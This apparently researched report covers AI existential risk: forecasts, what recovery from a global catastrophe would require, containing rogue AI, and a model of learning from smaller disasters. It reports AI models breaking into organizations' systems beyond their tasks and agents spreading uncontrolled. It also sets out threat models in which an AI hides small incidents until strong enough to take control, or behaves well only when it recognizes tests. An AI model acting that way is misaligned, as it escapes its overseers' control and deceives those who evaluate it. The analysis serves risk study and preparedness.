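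Discussion did little to settle the disagreement about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views for eight weeks in 2023. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. This time the definition included a collapse lasting at least a million years. The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, which included extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Their median estimates were then 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about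 when AI would do severe harm.

The tournament's AI forecasts are now old, and some of the assumptions behind them were probably too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, though accuracy on short-term questions doesn't prove that anyone can forecast extinction. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 more than experts have, which could narrow the gap between the groups.

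The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey kept the 10% threshold for a catastrophe but asked about two possible futures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate is 10%. In the second case, the median expert also attributes about two-thirds of the total risk of global catastrophe to AI. The institute calculated this share for each respondent before taking the median, which avoids the problem with the tournament ratios.

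Smaller disasters look much more likely. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe by that date was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Experts therefore expect people to contain most harmful AI events well before they become global. The published results do not include a forecast of extinction, so they do not directly update the 2022 figures of 18% and 25%.

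## What recovery would require

Survivors of an uncontained global catastrophe would need safe water within days and food within weeks. Over months and years, they would need electricity, fuel, skilled workers, factories, trade and a government that could organize the recovery. If AI systems caused the disaster, survivors would also have to find and stop those systems and replace any software they had corrupted.

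Few people study what recovery from a global catastrophe would require. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for it and that governments gain little from planning for a world without most of its people. The evidence comes mainly from past disasters, computer models and a few exercises.

### Enough people

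Humanity could rebuild from a very small population. In a 2020 EA Forum essay on civilizational collapse, Luisa Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The group has higher rates of some inherited diseases, but it grew quickly.

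Rodriguez considered three disasters and judged how likely each was to cause extinction within about a generation, assuming that civilization collapsed.

| Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

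Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She is optimistic mainly because survivors would live in scattered groups, so a drought that killed one group would not kill the others. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but she doubts that groups that large would be so likely to die out.

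An AI system that hunted survivors, or a mirror bacterium that spread through soil, would break the assumption that groups of survivors live or die independently. Rodriguez also worries that groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and become too small to last. Her estimates leave out second disasters, permanent stagnation and permanent dictatorship, so they only partly show whether a collapse is recoverable.

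History offers some evidence on how long recovery takes. The figures below are rough, and historians dispute most of them.

| Disaster | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1351 | 30% to 60% of the population | About 150 to 200 years, and longer in England |
| Fall of the Greek palaces, around 1200 BC | Central government and writing | Writing returned after about 400 years |
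| Decline of the city of Rome after the second century | From about 1 million people to perhaps 30,000 | The city reached 1 million again in the 1930s |
| Central Mexico in the century after 1519 | 80% to 95% of the Indigenous population | Numbers recovered in the 19th or 20th century, but the Indigenous states never did |

The Black Death shows that a society can lose half its people without collapsing. Kings, courts and churches kept functioning, and wages rose because workers were scarce. But the plague left fields, ploughs and buildings intact, so it resembles only the mildest of Rodriguez's cases. The plague also kept returning, which is one reason the population took so long to recover.

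The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a closer parallel to a disaster with an adversary. Epidemics killed most of the people while the Spanish were taking control, and the survivors could not rebuild the states they had lost. The population eventually recovered, but under other rulers.

All of these disasters were regional, so people elsewhere kept the skills and goods that the survivors had lost. Most people at the time also farmed, and could feed themselves if trade stopped. Today only about a quarter of the world's workers farm. In rich countries only a few percent do, and they depend on machines and bought fertilizer. But modern survivors would know that germs cause disease, and they would inherit far more tools, metal and stored food than any medieval village had.

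### Food and water

City water systems need electric pumps and treatment chemicals. When the systems stop, people drink from rivers, and cholera and dysentery spread. Boiling the water makes it safe but takes fuel. Towns with wells, hand pumps and a stock of chlorine could avoid most deaths from these diseases.

Food would last longer, and Rodriguez expects a "grace period" of one to ten years in which a shrinking population lives on the contents of shops and warehouses while learning to farm, fish or hunt. After that, even in her mildest case, she expects only tens of millions to survive indefinitely if the world's food, water and power systems stay down. Billions of people who survived the original disaster could therefore die even if, as she concludes, extinction is exceedingly unlikely.

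Nuclear war is the most severe threat to food supplies that researchers have modelled in detail. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth for about a decade. Climate, crop and fishery models give the following results for three hypothetical wars.

| War | Soot | Deaths from the explosions | Largest fall in crop calories | People without food after two years |
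|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | About 7% | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead, and that governments concentrate the remaining food on as many people as it can keep alive. It uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. If people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, everyone could eat after the larger war between India and Pakistan. After the war between the United States and Russia, even perfect sharing would not feed everyone without new sources of food.

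Researchers call foods that can withstand such disasters "resilient foods". The review *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) includes established methods, such as moving crops to warmer regions, growing seaweed and grazing cattle on grass. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models the 150-million-tonne case with and without trade. It adds rationing, storage of surplus food for the coldest years, and new sources such as protein from bacteria that feed on methane.

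*Food Without Sun* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) estimated that in an extreme case only 10% of people could survive five years on stored food, but that resilient foods could raise that to as much as 97% if people could get and afford them. *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* accounts for wrecked infrastructure, bad politics and economic collapse, any of which could stop people from adopting the foods. It estimates that a $23 million pilot study of one food would cut famine deaths by 0.66%. If 5 billion people would otherwise starve, that is 33 million lives saved for less than a dollar each, but the estimate relies heavily on subjective judgements.

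A cyberattack or pandemic that shut down industry would deprive farms of fertilizer, pesticides and diesel, but not sunlight. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021) modelled the effect on maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. In the model, yields fell by 10% to 30% in the first year and by 34% to 43% once farmers had used up their supplies. Losses were largest in industrialized regions and smaller in Africa. *Catastrophic risks to food*, a guide by ALLFED, a group that researches how to feed people after disasters, puts the worst loss of staple foods at 48%.

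The world feeds roughly a third of its crop calories to animals, so people could make up much of such a loss by eating those crops themselves. Delivering the food would be harder, because grain in Iowa might be needed in Cairo when there is little fuel for trucks or ships. Trade modelling suggests that most countries would lose a quarter to half of their food imports after an infrastructure collapse, compared with at least half after a nuclear war that produced 37 million tonnes of soot.

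*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) goes further and examines whether the United States could feed itself without farming. It finds that this seems feasible with some warning, mainly by using natural gas to grow edible bacteria, which companies already sell as animal feed. The same method might help if mirror bacteria destroyed crops. But it needs gas wells, steel tanks and electricity, so it would fail in a disaster that also destroyed industry. The paper focuses on the United States because few countries are better placed, and it is still unclear whether the rest of the world could do the same.

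Most threats to food are temporary because soot falls out of the sky and survivors can plant saved seed. A permanent loss of food would require something that kept destroying crops, such as a plant disease that nobody could control or an adversary that attacked farms.

### Restarting the power grid

A large power station needs electricity to run its pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate any, and it normally takes that power from the grid. If the whole grid shuts down, operators have to perform a "black start", rebuilding the grid from the few stations that can start without outside power.

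Operators restarting a grid usually begin with a hydroelectric dam, since opening its gates takes little power, or with a gas turbine that has its own diesel generator or batteries. Suppose a dam can supply 50 megawatts and a 500-megawatt gas-fired plant needs 30 to start. Operators connect the two with a single power line and start the gas plant, which can then start several others. The power supply grows quickly after that, so the first connection matters most. If the dam or that line fails, the gas plant stays idle even though it is in working order.

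At every step, operators must match supply to demand almost exactly. When demand is too high, the generators slow down, and safety equipment disconnects them to prevent damage. Operators therefore reconnect customers a few districts at a time. Demand is difficult to estimate because, after hours without power, every fridge and heater in a district switches on at once. Once several regions are running separately, operators can join them, but only after matching the voltage and timing of their currents.

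They also have to work quickly, because the backup batteries at substations and telephone masts typically last only hours. When those run out, crews must drive to each site and operate the switches by hand. The gas network may also need electricity to keep fuel moving to the power stations.

Restarting a power grid after a total shutdown, known as a black start, takes hours or days if the equipment is intact and outside help is available. When almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, operators used hydroelectric dams and connections to France and Morocco to restore nearly all of it by the next morning. But when Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's power lines in 2017, some customers waited about 11 months for electricity. After a worldwide shutdown there would be no outside help, and if attackers had corrupted the control software, operators could not trust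 what their screens showed.

A town with a hydroelectric dam and a few engineers could power itself while it waited for the rest of the grid to come back. The danger is that the engineers die, leave or go hungry before they get the power running.

### The dispute over coal

If civilization collapsed for generations, people might have to industrialize again without the fuel their ancestors used. Britain's industrial revolution ran on coal that miners could reach with picks and simple pumps, and most of that coal is gone. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that civilization would probably recover even if 99% of people died. But he considers the depletion of easily reached fossil fuels one of the main reasons it might not, and an argument for leaving some coal in the ground.

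Coal provided heat for making iron, cement and glass, powered the pumps that drained the mines, and moved the trains that carried more coal. Solar panels and modern wind turbines could do much of this work, but making them takes an industrial economy, which the survivors would not yet have.

The optimists reply that plenty of coal still lies near the surface. The largest open-pit mines in Wyoming each produce several times as much coal in a year as all of Britain did in 1800. Survivors would also inherit billions of tonnes of refined steel in bridges, cars and buildings, and melting scrap takes much less energy than making steel from ore. Iron can also be made with charcoal instead of coal, as some still is in Brazil. People could build simple hydroelectric dams with old technology, and they would know from the start which inventions worked.

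Much of the remaining surface coal lies under tens of metres of rock and soil, which mining companies remove with giant machines. It is also concentrated in a few places, so survivors in West Africa, for example, could make little use of a mine in Wyoming. A shortage of coal therefore seems more likely to delay recovery or restrict it to certain regions than to prevent it. The risk grows as people burn the remaining coal, and a long delay would leave more time for other disasters to happen.

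### Skills, factories and trade

Libraries would preserve most written knowledge, but many skills are hard to learn from books. Rodriguez discusses European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. But she also estimates that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and that more than 50 million of them would still have the knowledge, land and tools to feed themselves.

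Industrial skills are rarer and easier to lose. In the 2000s, the United States found that it could no longer make a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, because most of the people who had made it were gone. Even though the country was rich and at peace, relearning the process took years and tens of millions of dollars.

The risk of losing a skill depends on how many people have it. Suppose a factory needs ten kinds of specialist and a disaster kills 90% of people at random. If 50 people in the region have each skill, there is a 95% chance that at least one specialist of each kind survives. If only 20 do, the chance is 27%. The figures are invented, but the example illustrates how survivors might keep bicycles and radios running for decades while losing the rarer skills needed to make computer chips.

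Copies of AI models could preserve some of this knowledge. Survivors could use a small model on a solar-powered laptop to learn how to repair a pump or treat an infection. But after an AI disaster, they might reasonably refuse to trust it, and nobody could check its advice if the experts were dead.

Trade matters because no country makes everything it uses. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys parts from hundreds of suppliers. An expert told Rodriguez that some researchers expect the economy to collapse if 40% of people die or stop working, though she could not find a written source. But she thinks 4 billion survivors would keep essential systems running in at least some regions, which could then supply the others.

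Survivors could also do without the most advanced products. A world that made only 1970s electronics could still run hospitals, railways and power stations. It would be poorer, but it could go on improving its technology. The loss would become permanent only if something kept preventing progress, such as constant war or a government that forbade it.

### A government worth restoring

Food reserves and spare transformers are of little use unless someone can decide who gets them. Survivors would need authorities that people obey and some way to pay workers and settle disputes. According to Roman's *Theories and Models*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse in political terms, as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of complexity.

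Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, doubts that restoring the old order should always be the aim. He wrote a chapter on how inequality makes societies fragile for the academic collection *How Worlds Collapse*. In his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*, he uses "Goliaths" to mean societies in which a few people dominate the rest through control of resources and violence. He argues that ordinary people often did better after such societies fell. Skeletons suggest, for example, that people in some areas were taller and healthier after the fall of the Roman Empire.

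Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse than Rome's. Roman farmers could walk away from the empire and still eat, but most people today depend on systems they could not replace, and states now have nuclear weapons. He is gloomier on this point than Rodriguez and MacAskill, who ask mainly whether people would survive and rebuild. Kemp also asks who would control what they built. If he is right that concentrated power causes collapse, a recovery that put the same kind of rulers back in charge would make another collapse more likely.

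Gruetzemacher cites Haydn Belfield's chapter in the same collection, "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", to support the view that the quality of a recovery, including whether people keep reliable knowledge and restore democratic government, affects existential risk. Gruetzemacher adds that a recovery would be inadequate if it repaired the infrastructure but concentrated power or closed off future choices. This is close to the test of freedom that separates recoverable catastrophes from unrecoverable ones.

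In the first month after a catastrophe, an unelected general who can distribute grain may save more lives than a parliament that cannot meet. Survivors would need to accept such emergency rule without letting it become permanent, which is easier if the law already sets who takes over, for how long, and who can remove them.

### When AI systems caused the disaster

People cannot safely begin repairs while the AI systems responsible are still running, and finding those systems may take months. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews several incidents, including the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intruder largely with its own AI defences, but the two companies did not publicly identify the models until five days after its first announcement.

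Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The earliest was in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. IST says the full number of affected organizations is still unclear, and that Hugging Face may have been unusually well placed to notice because it is an AI company. The models in these cases were trying to complete narrow tasks, and a system trying to stay hidden would be harder to find.

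Governments would also need to know who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises at RAND in which current and former officials and researchers played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. A week later in the game, the players learned that it came from uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world.

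The players wanted opposite responses depending on who was behind the attack. If China had attacked, they would have treated it as an act of war and prepared for conflict over Taiwan. If no one controlled the agents, they would have needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not do both, but some steps made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have reached.

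Players also wanted to turn off only the most dangerous machines, but they did not know which machines those were, whether the government could reach them, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. They said the United States had no detailed plan for this. The game is decent evidence that experienced officials did not know of such a plan, but two hours of play with 10 to 16 people can't show which plan would work.

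*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and developers had no shared criteria for recognizing a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It recommends that regular drills be held, that employees who raise the alarm be protected, and that governments consider mandatory reporting of incidents. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and its standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

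Isolating the AI systems could itself do great harm. Gruetzemacher sorts the possible measures into three classes. The mildest measures affect no more than one data centre. Intermediate measures include cutting off networks, closing groups of data centres and recalling robots. The most extreme is an emergency shutdown of power and factories, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He argues that the harm from a measure should be roughly in proportion to the harm it prevents.

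Preparation reduces the deaths a network shutdown would cause, which affects when a government should order one. Suppose a national shutdown would kill 50,000 people in a country without food reserves or manual backups, and 5,000 in a country with both. Suppose also that an uncontrolled AI system has a 10% chance of killing 200,000 people in either country, for an expected 20,000 deaths. On these invented figures, the prepared country should shut down its network and the unprepared one should wait. Food stores and hand-operated water pumps are therefore part of the defence against AI, because they let a government act sooner.

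There may be no good way to stop rogue AI systems that have already spread worldwide. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic options: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools built to fight the rogue system. It concludes that none is likely to be reliable, that countries need to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most.

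### Software that people can trust

Once people have contained the AI systems, they have to restore the computers. After the NotPetya cyberattack, Maersk needed a clean copy of the system that controlled access to its network. It found one in Ghana, where a power cut had by chance taken the computer offline before the attack. If AI systems had been inside a network for months, recent backups might be corrupted too, and staff would have to restore older ones and lose any data recorded since.

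Reading a program's source code is not always enough to show that the program is safe. A compiler turns source code into something a machine can run, and in 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained that it can secretly add a flaw to everything it builds. Even a compiler with clean source code can carry the flaw if an infected compiler built it. Engineers can guard against this by building the same program with independent tools on separate machines and comparing the results. Checking a whole economy's software this way would take a long time, so they would have to begin with power, water and hospitals.

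Gruetzemacher suggests that computers should restart in a limited "safe mode" until engineers have checked them. Replacing networks and computers outright would give almost complete confidence, but he thinks governments would do this only after a near-existential disaster. People would be tempted to reconnect early, when they were hungry and the danger seemed to have passed.

Some copies of an escaped model may be impossible to get back. A model's weights are a file, and every copy works as well as the original. If people must find 1,000 copies and have an independent 99.9% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is about 37%. If a developer published the weights, people all over the world may have downloaded them lawfully, and no government has a complete list of who did.

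Stopping copies from running would be more realistic. The largest models need many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to track than files. Governments could register large groups of chips, monitor their sale and inspect the data centres that use them. These controls would weaken over time, since better chips and more efficient programs would let people run the same model on less equipment. Recovery would then mean building defences good enough to withstand an old and dangerous model.

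Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the world, and that countries should make resilience central to their AI strategies. A country that practised recovering from small incidents would have some of the people and tools it needed to recover from a large one.

### Facing AI a second time

A civilization that recovered would probably build advanced AI again. People would know that it was possible, and a shortage of workers and competition between countries would again push them towards it.

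Survivors might redevelop advanced AI faster than people developed it the first time. If copies of old models survived, a rebuilt society would need only enough chips and electricity to run them, and would not have to repeat decades of research. Knowledge of how to make AI safe might be less likely to survive, because much of it lies in the experience of researchers, inspectors and engineers, so survivors could have the models without anyone who understood their faults.

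The speed of recovery would matter. Many of the people in charge would still remember the disaster after 30 years, but after 300, their successors might know it only as a story and disagree about whether AI was really to blame.

A rebuilt civilization could also have different values. MacAskill argues that moral progress is less inevitable than it seems, and that slavery might have lasted into the industrial age if the abolition movement had failed. A rebuilt civilization could therefore have modern technology and much crueller rulers, who would decide how to use its AI systems. Kemp's history suggests, more hopefully, that the fall of unequal states could let people build freer ones. There are few relevant cases, and none involves a society that had already built AI.

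Suppose civilization has a 90% chance of recovering from a disaster, and that after recovering it makes a second attempt at advanced AI. The total chance of a permanent catastrophe is then 10% plus 90% of the risk in the second attempt.

| Risk in the second attempt | Total chance of a permanent catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 37% |

These figures are invented too. If the risk from AI would have been 30% without the disaster, the survivors would have to reduce it to about 22% in the second attempt to bring the total risk back to 30%. If the risk would have been 10%, they would have to eliminate it.

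## When trial and error can reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe

People who built advanced AI a second time might do better, mainly because they would know something about what went wrong the first time. Engineers and doctors have made boilers, bridges and drugs safer in much the same way, by finding out why earlier ones hurt people. But this only works if somebody is left to find the cause and is free to act on it. After an unrecoverable catastrophe, nobody could do both, so any lessons would have to come from smaller disasters.

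### The case for trial and error

The philosopher Karl Popper made the political case for trial and error in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed "utopian" reformers, who design an ideal society and then try to rebuild everything to match it. He preferred "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government makes one limited change, such as a new unemployment insurance scheme, and sees what happens. In a passage quoted by the website Econlib, Popper describes a reformer who goes step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved".

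Small steps limit the damage a bad idea can do. They also make mistakes easier to trace, because a government that reorganized its farms, railways and taxes in the same year might never know which change had caused a famine. The entry *piecemeal social engineering* compares the method to scientific experiments and adds Popper's condition that people must be willing to recognize their errors. People must also be free to point errors out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* says he expected social progress to come from such openness to criticism. A permanent dictatorship would therefore end trial and error in politics even if it killed nobody.

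In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with the dangers of technology. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them, while resilience means learning from harm how to recover in better shape. He thought resilience was usually better because nobody can predict most dangers, so a society that tries to prevent all of them will spend much of its money on the wrong ones.

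Precautions can also be dangerous. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, describes Wildavsky's argument against banning very slightly toxic chemicals with a long record of use, which is that manufacturers may replace them with chemicals people know much less about. A law that requires everyone to follow today's safest practice also stops anyone from discovering a safer one.

In March 1979, part of the core of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Four days later, in the magazine letter *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his view that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. The accident wrecked the reactor but caused no immediate deaths, so it was an error people could learn from.

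### Errors that nobody can learn from

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks. It requires people to see what happened, limit the damage and do better next time, and an existential catastrophe would leave no opportunity to try again. He also rejects waiting for a clear demonstration of the danger before acting, because the demonstration "might itself be the end".

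Nick Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the atomic bomb test of July 1945. Beforehand, some people worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists couldn't check by setting off a smaller atomic bomb, because this was the first one. They had to rely on calculations, which turned out to be right.

Wildavsky preferred resilience but accepted exceptions. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a system in which the slightest error could spread throughout and cause a catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky and Bostrom therefore agree about what to do in the extreme case, and differ mainly in how much attention they give it.

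In an essay for IEET, the sociologist Steve Fuller argues that humans are not powerful enough to make a weapon that could kill everyone, but are strong enough to recover from the errors of normal science. If he is right, people can always learn by trial and error. But RAND's researchers accepted industrial gases as a true extinction threat, and a permanent dictatorship would not need a weapon that killed everyone.

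Relying on foresight requires people to get their precautions right the first time, which Bostrom called "a tall order" for almost any institution in a 2013 paper. He warned that a clumsy attempt could backfire, since a government might use a speculative danger to justify attacking a rival or restricting civil liberties. Evidence from real events would make it harder to invent or exaggerate a threat.

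The two positions are compatible, because people may learn from smaller errors about a final one, which would leave them no chance to learn afterward. Bostrom notes that impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, though he adds that most serious existential risks have no such precedent. He also thinks a major catastrophe short of an existential one might persuade people to take existential risks seriously, but he calls this the worst possible way to focus people's minds.

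### Four conditions

A smaller disaster can reduce the risk of a permanent one only if it comes first. With asteroids, this is very likely, because small ones are far more common than large ones. In 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity arrives perhaps once in many millions of years. An AI system trying to take control could reverse this order, because it would have a reason to avoid small incidents that might alert people and to wait until it was strong enough to win.

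Lessons from a smaller disaster help prevent a permanent one only if the two share causes. Isolating visibly ill people stopped SARS, but it would do little against a disease that spread for years before anyone felt sick. Researchers disagree about whether weak and strong AI systems fail for the same reasons.

Even when the causes are the same, people may misidentify them. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight and killed 35 people. Investigators thought fire was the most likely cause, so engineers modified the planes to guard against it, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people. Engineers then put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal failed, which showed that the cause was fatigue. Engineers could still correct their mistake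 after the second accident, but if people misread a warning about AI, civilization might not get another chance.

Finally, the remedy has to arrive in time. Investigators must find the cause, engineers must design a remedy, and companies in many countries must adopt it. If this takes five years and developers release a much more capable AI system every year, the remedy will be designed for a system that is five generations old.

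### A model with two kinds of disaster

A simple model with invented inputs can show how much these conditions matter. It covers a period T of 30 years. Recoverable disasters happen at a rate r of 0.10 a year, or about one a decade, and unrecoverable ones at a rate u of 0.01 a year, or about one a century. After the first recoverable disaster, people put a remedy in place with a lag L of two years, which reduces u by a fraction e of 80%. The model assumes that no other recoverable disasters follow.

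If both rates stayed the same forever, the chance that the first disaster of either kind was recoverable would be r/(r + u), or about 91%. The chance of getting through the 30 years without an unrecoverable disaster is

exp(−r(T−L)−uT) + [r/(r+eu)] × exp(−(1−e)uT−euL) × [1−exp(−(r+eu)(T−L))]

where exp(−x) means e^(−x), using the mathematical constant 2.718… and not the fraction e above. If something happens at a constant rate u, exp(−uT) is the chance that it does not happen at all in T years.

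The part of the formula before the plus sign covers the case where people avoid an unrecoverable disaster for all 30 years without ever benefiting from a lesson. In this case, they have no recoverable disaster in the first 28 years, so no remedy takes effect before the period ends. The chance of this is 4.5%.

The rest of the formula covers people who do benefit. It helps to divide the unrecoverable danger into the part that the remedy would remove, eu or 0.8% a year, and the part that it would not, (1−e)u or 0.2% a year. To survive in this way, people need three things to happen:

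- No disaster of the kind that the remedy cannot prevent occurs in the 30 years. The chance of this is exp(−(1−e)uT), or 94.2%.
- A recoverable disaster happens within the first 28 years, before any unrecoverable disaster that the remedy could have prevented. The two expressions in square brackets, multiplied together, give 88.1%.
- No preventable disaster strikes during the two years in which people are preparing the remedy. The chance of this is exp(−euL), or 98.4%.

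Multiplying these gives 81.6%. Adding the 4.5% gives 86.1%, so the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe is 13.9%. Without any learning, it would be 25.9%.

| Assumptions | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|
| People learn nothing | 25.9% |
| People learn, with the figures above | 13.9% |
| Recoverable disasters are as rare as unrecoverable ones (r = 0.01) | 23.6% |
| The remedy removes only 50% of the danger | 18.6% |
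| The remedy takes ten years | 18.8% |
| People draw the wrong lesson and raise the danger by half | 32.4% |
| The remedy is perfect and immediate | 8.8% |
| People adopt the 80% remedy at the start, without a disaster | 5.8% |

Learning reduces the risk very little when recoverable disasters are rare. With r at 0.01, the chance of having one in the first 28 years is only about 24%, and an unrecoverable disaster is just as likely to come first. Even a perfect and immediate remedy leaves a risk of 8.8%, because it cannot help if the first disaster is unrecoverable.

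An 80% reduction is a demanding assumption because several things must go well. If 70% of the unrecoverable danger shares its causes with the earlier disaster, people have a 70% chance of drawing the right lesson, and the remedy removes 70% of the danger it addresses, the average reduction is only 34%. The risk would be about 21%, and people would gain less than half as much from learning as in the main case.

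The risk estimates so far are based on the recoverable disaster staying recoverable. If it has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, for example through a war or an emergency government that never gives up power, the total risk rises to about 22%. If that chance is about 15%, the total risk is as high as it would have been with no recoverable disaster and no learning. Even then, learning from the disaster once it had happened would be worthwhile, because without the lesson the risk would be about 36%.

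The superforecasters' figures from the 2022 tournament, about 10% and 18%, fall on either side of this line, and both leave out permanent dictatorships. The tournament's forecasts therefore do not show which side an AI catastrophe would fall on.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission from the results is the deaths caused by recoverable disasters. With r at 0.10, there is a 95% chance of at least one such disaster in 30 years, and each would kill at least 10 million people if it met Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold by death toll alone. Someone who looked only at the risk of a permanent catastrophe could conclude that more disasters would be better, since raising r from 0.01 to 0.10 cuts that risk from 23.6% to 13.9%.

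That conclusion would be wrong even if the deaths did not matter, because the protection comes from the remedy. Adopting the same remedy at the start would reduce the risk to 5.8% without killing anyone, but it is hard to know the remedy in advance. Laboratory tests, emergency drills and minor accidents can provide some of that knowledge with far less harm. Learning from them is much closer to what Popper and Wildavsky had in mind than waiting for a pandemic.

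In the model, the danger also stays constant until the remedy arrives. The danger from AI will probably rise as the systems become more capable, which would make delays more harmful. A recoverable disaster could raise the danger too, by killing safety researchers or starting a race to rebuild. In reality, other disasters could also follow the first. These might lead people to correct a mistaken lesson or remember a forgotten one, but each would kill more people and could become permanent.

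### What a clean record can prove

If an AI system has run for a long time without causing a disaster, that is some evidence that it is safe, but often weaker evidence than it seems.

If trials are independent and each has a chance p of failing, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the approximation is good when n is above 30.

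An AI system that passes 1,000 independent safety tests could therefore still fail up to 0.3% of the time. At 10 million uses a day, that would be up to 30,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the system fails less than once in 10 million uses, a company would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

Each year provides only one trial for unrecoverable disasters, so testing a remedy directly would take far too long. In the model, people would need 300 years without such a disaster to be 95% confident that the annual rate was below 1%, and 1,500 years to confirm that a remedy had reduced it to 0.2%. In practice, they would have to judge the remedy by its effect on smaller failures, which may not have the same causes.

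General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. With so few trials, the exact formula is better than the rule of three, and it rules out only annual risks above 53%, a level hardly anyone believed in.

Even these limits are too optimistic if the trials are not independent or do not resemble future conditions. A thousand tests may provide little more evidence than one if they all leave out the situation in which the system would fail. An AI system that recognized tests and behaved well during them could pass any number of them without showing how it would behave elsewhere.

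Humanity's record with natural disasters is much longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to estimate that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The rule of three gives about 1 in 67,000. They warn that these bounds do not cover dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear and biological war. The bounds do not cover AI for the same reason.

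### The anthropic shadow

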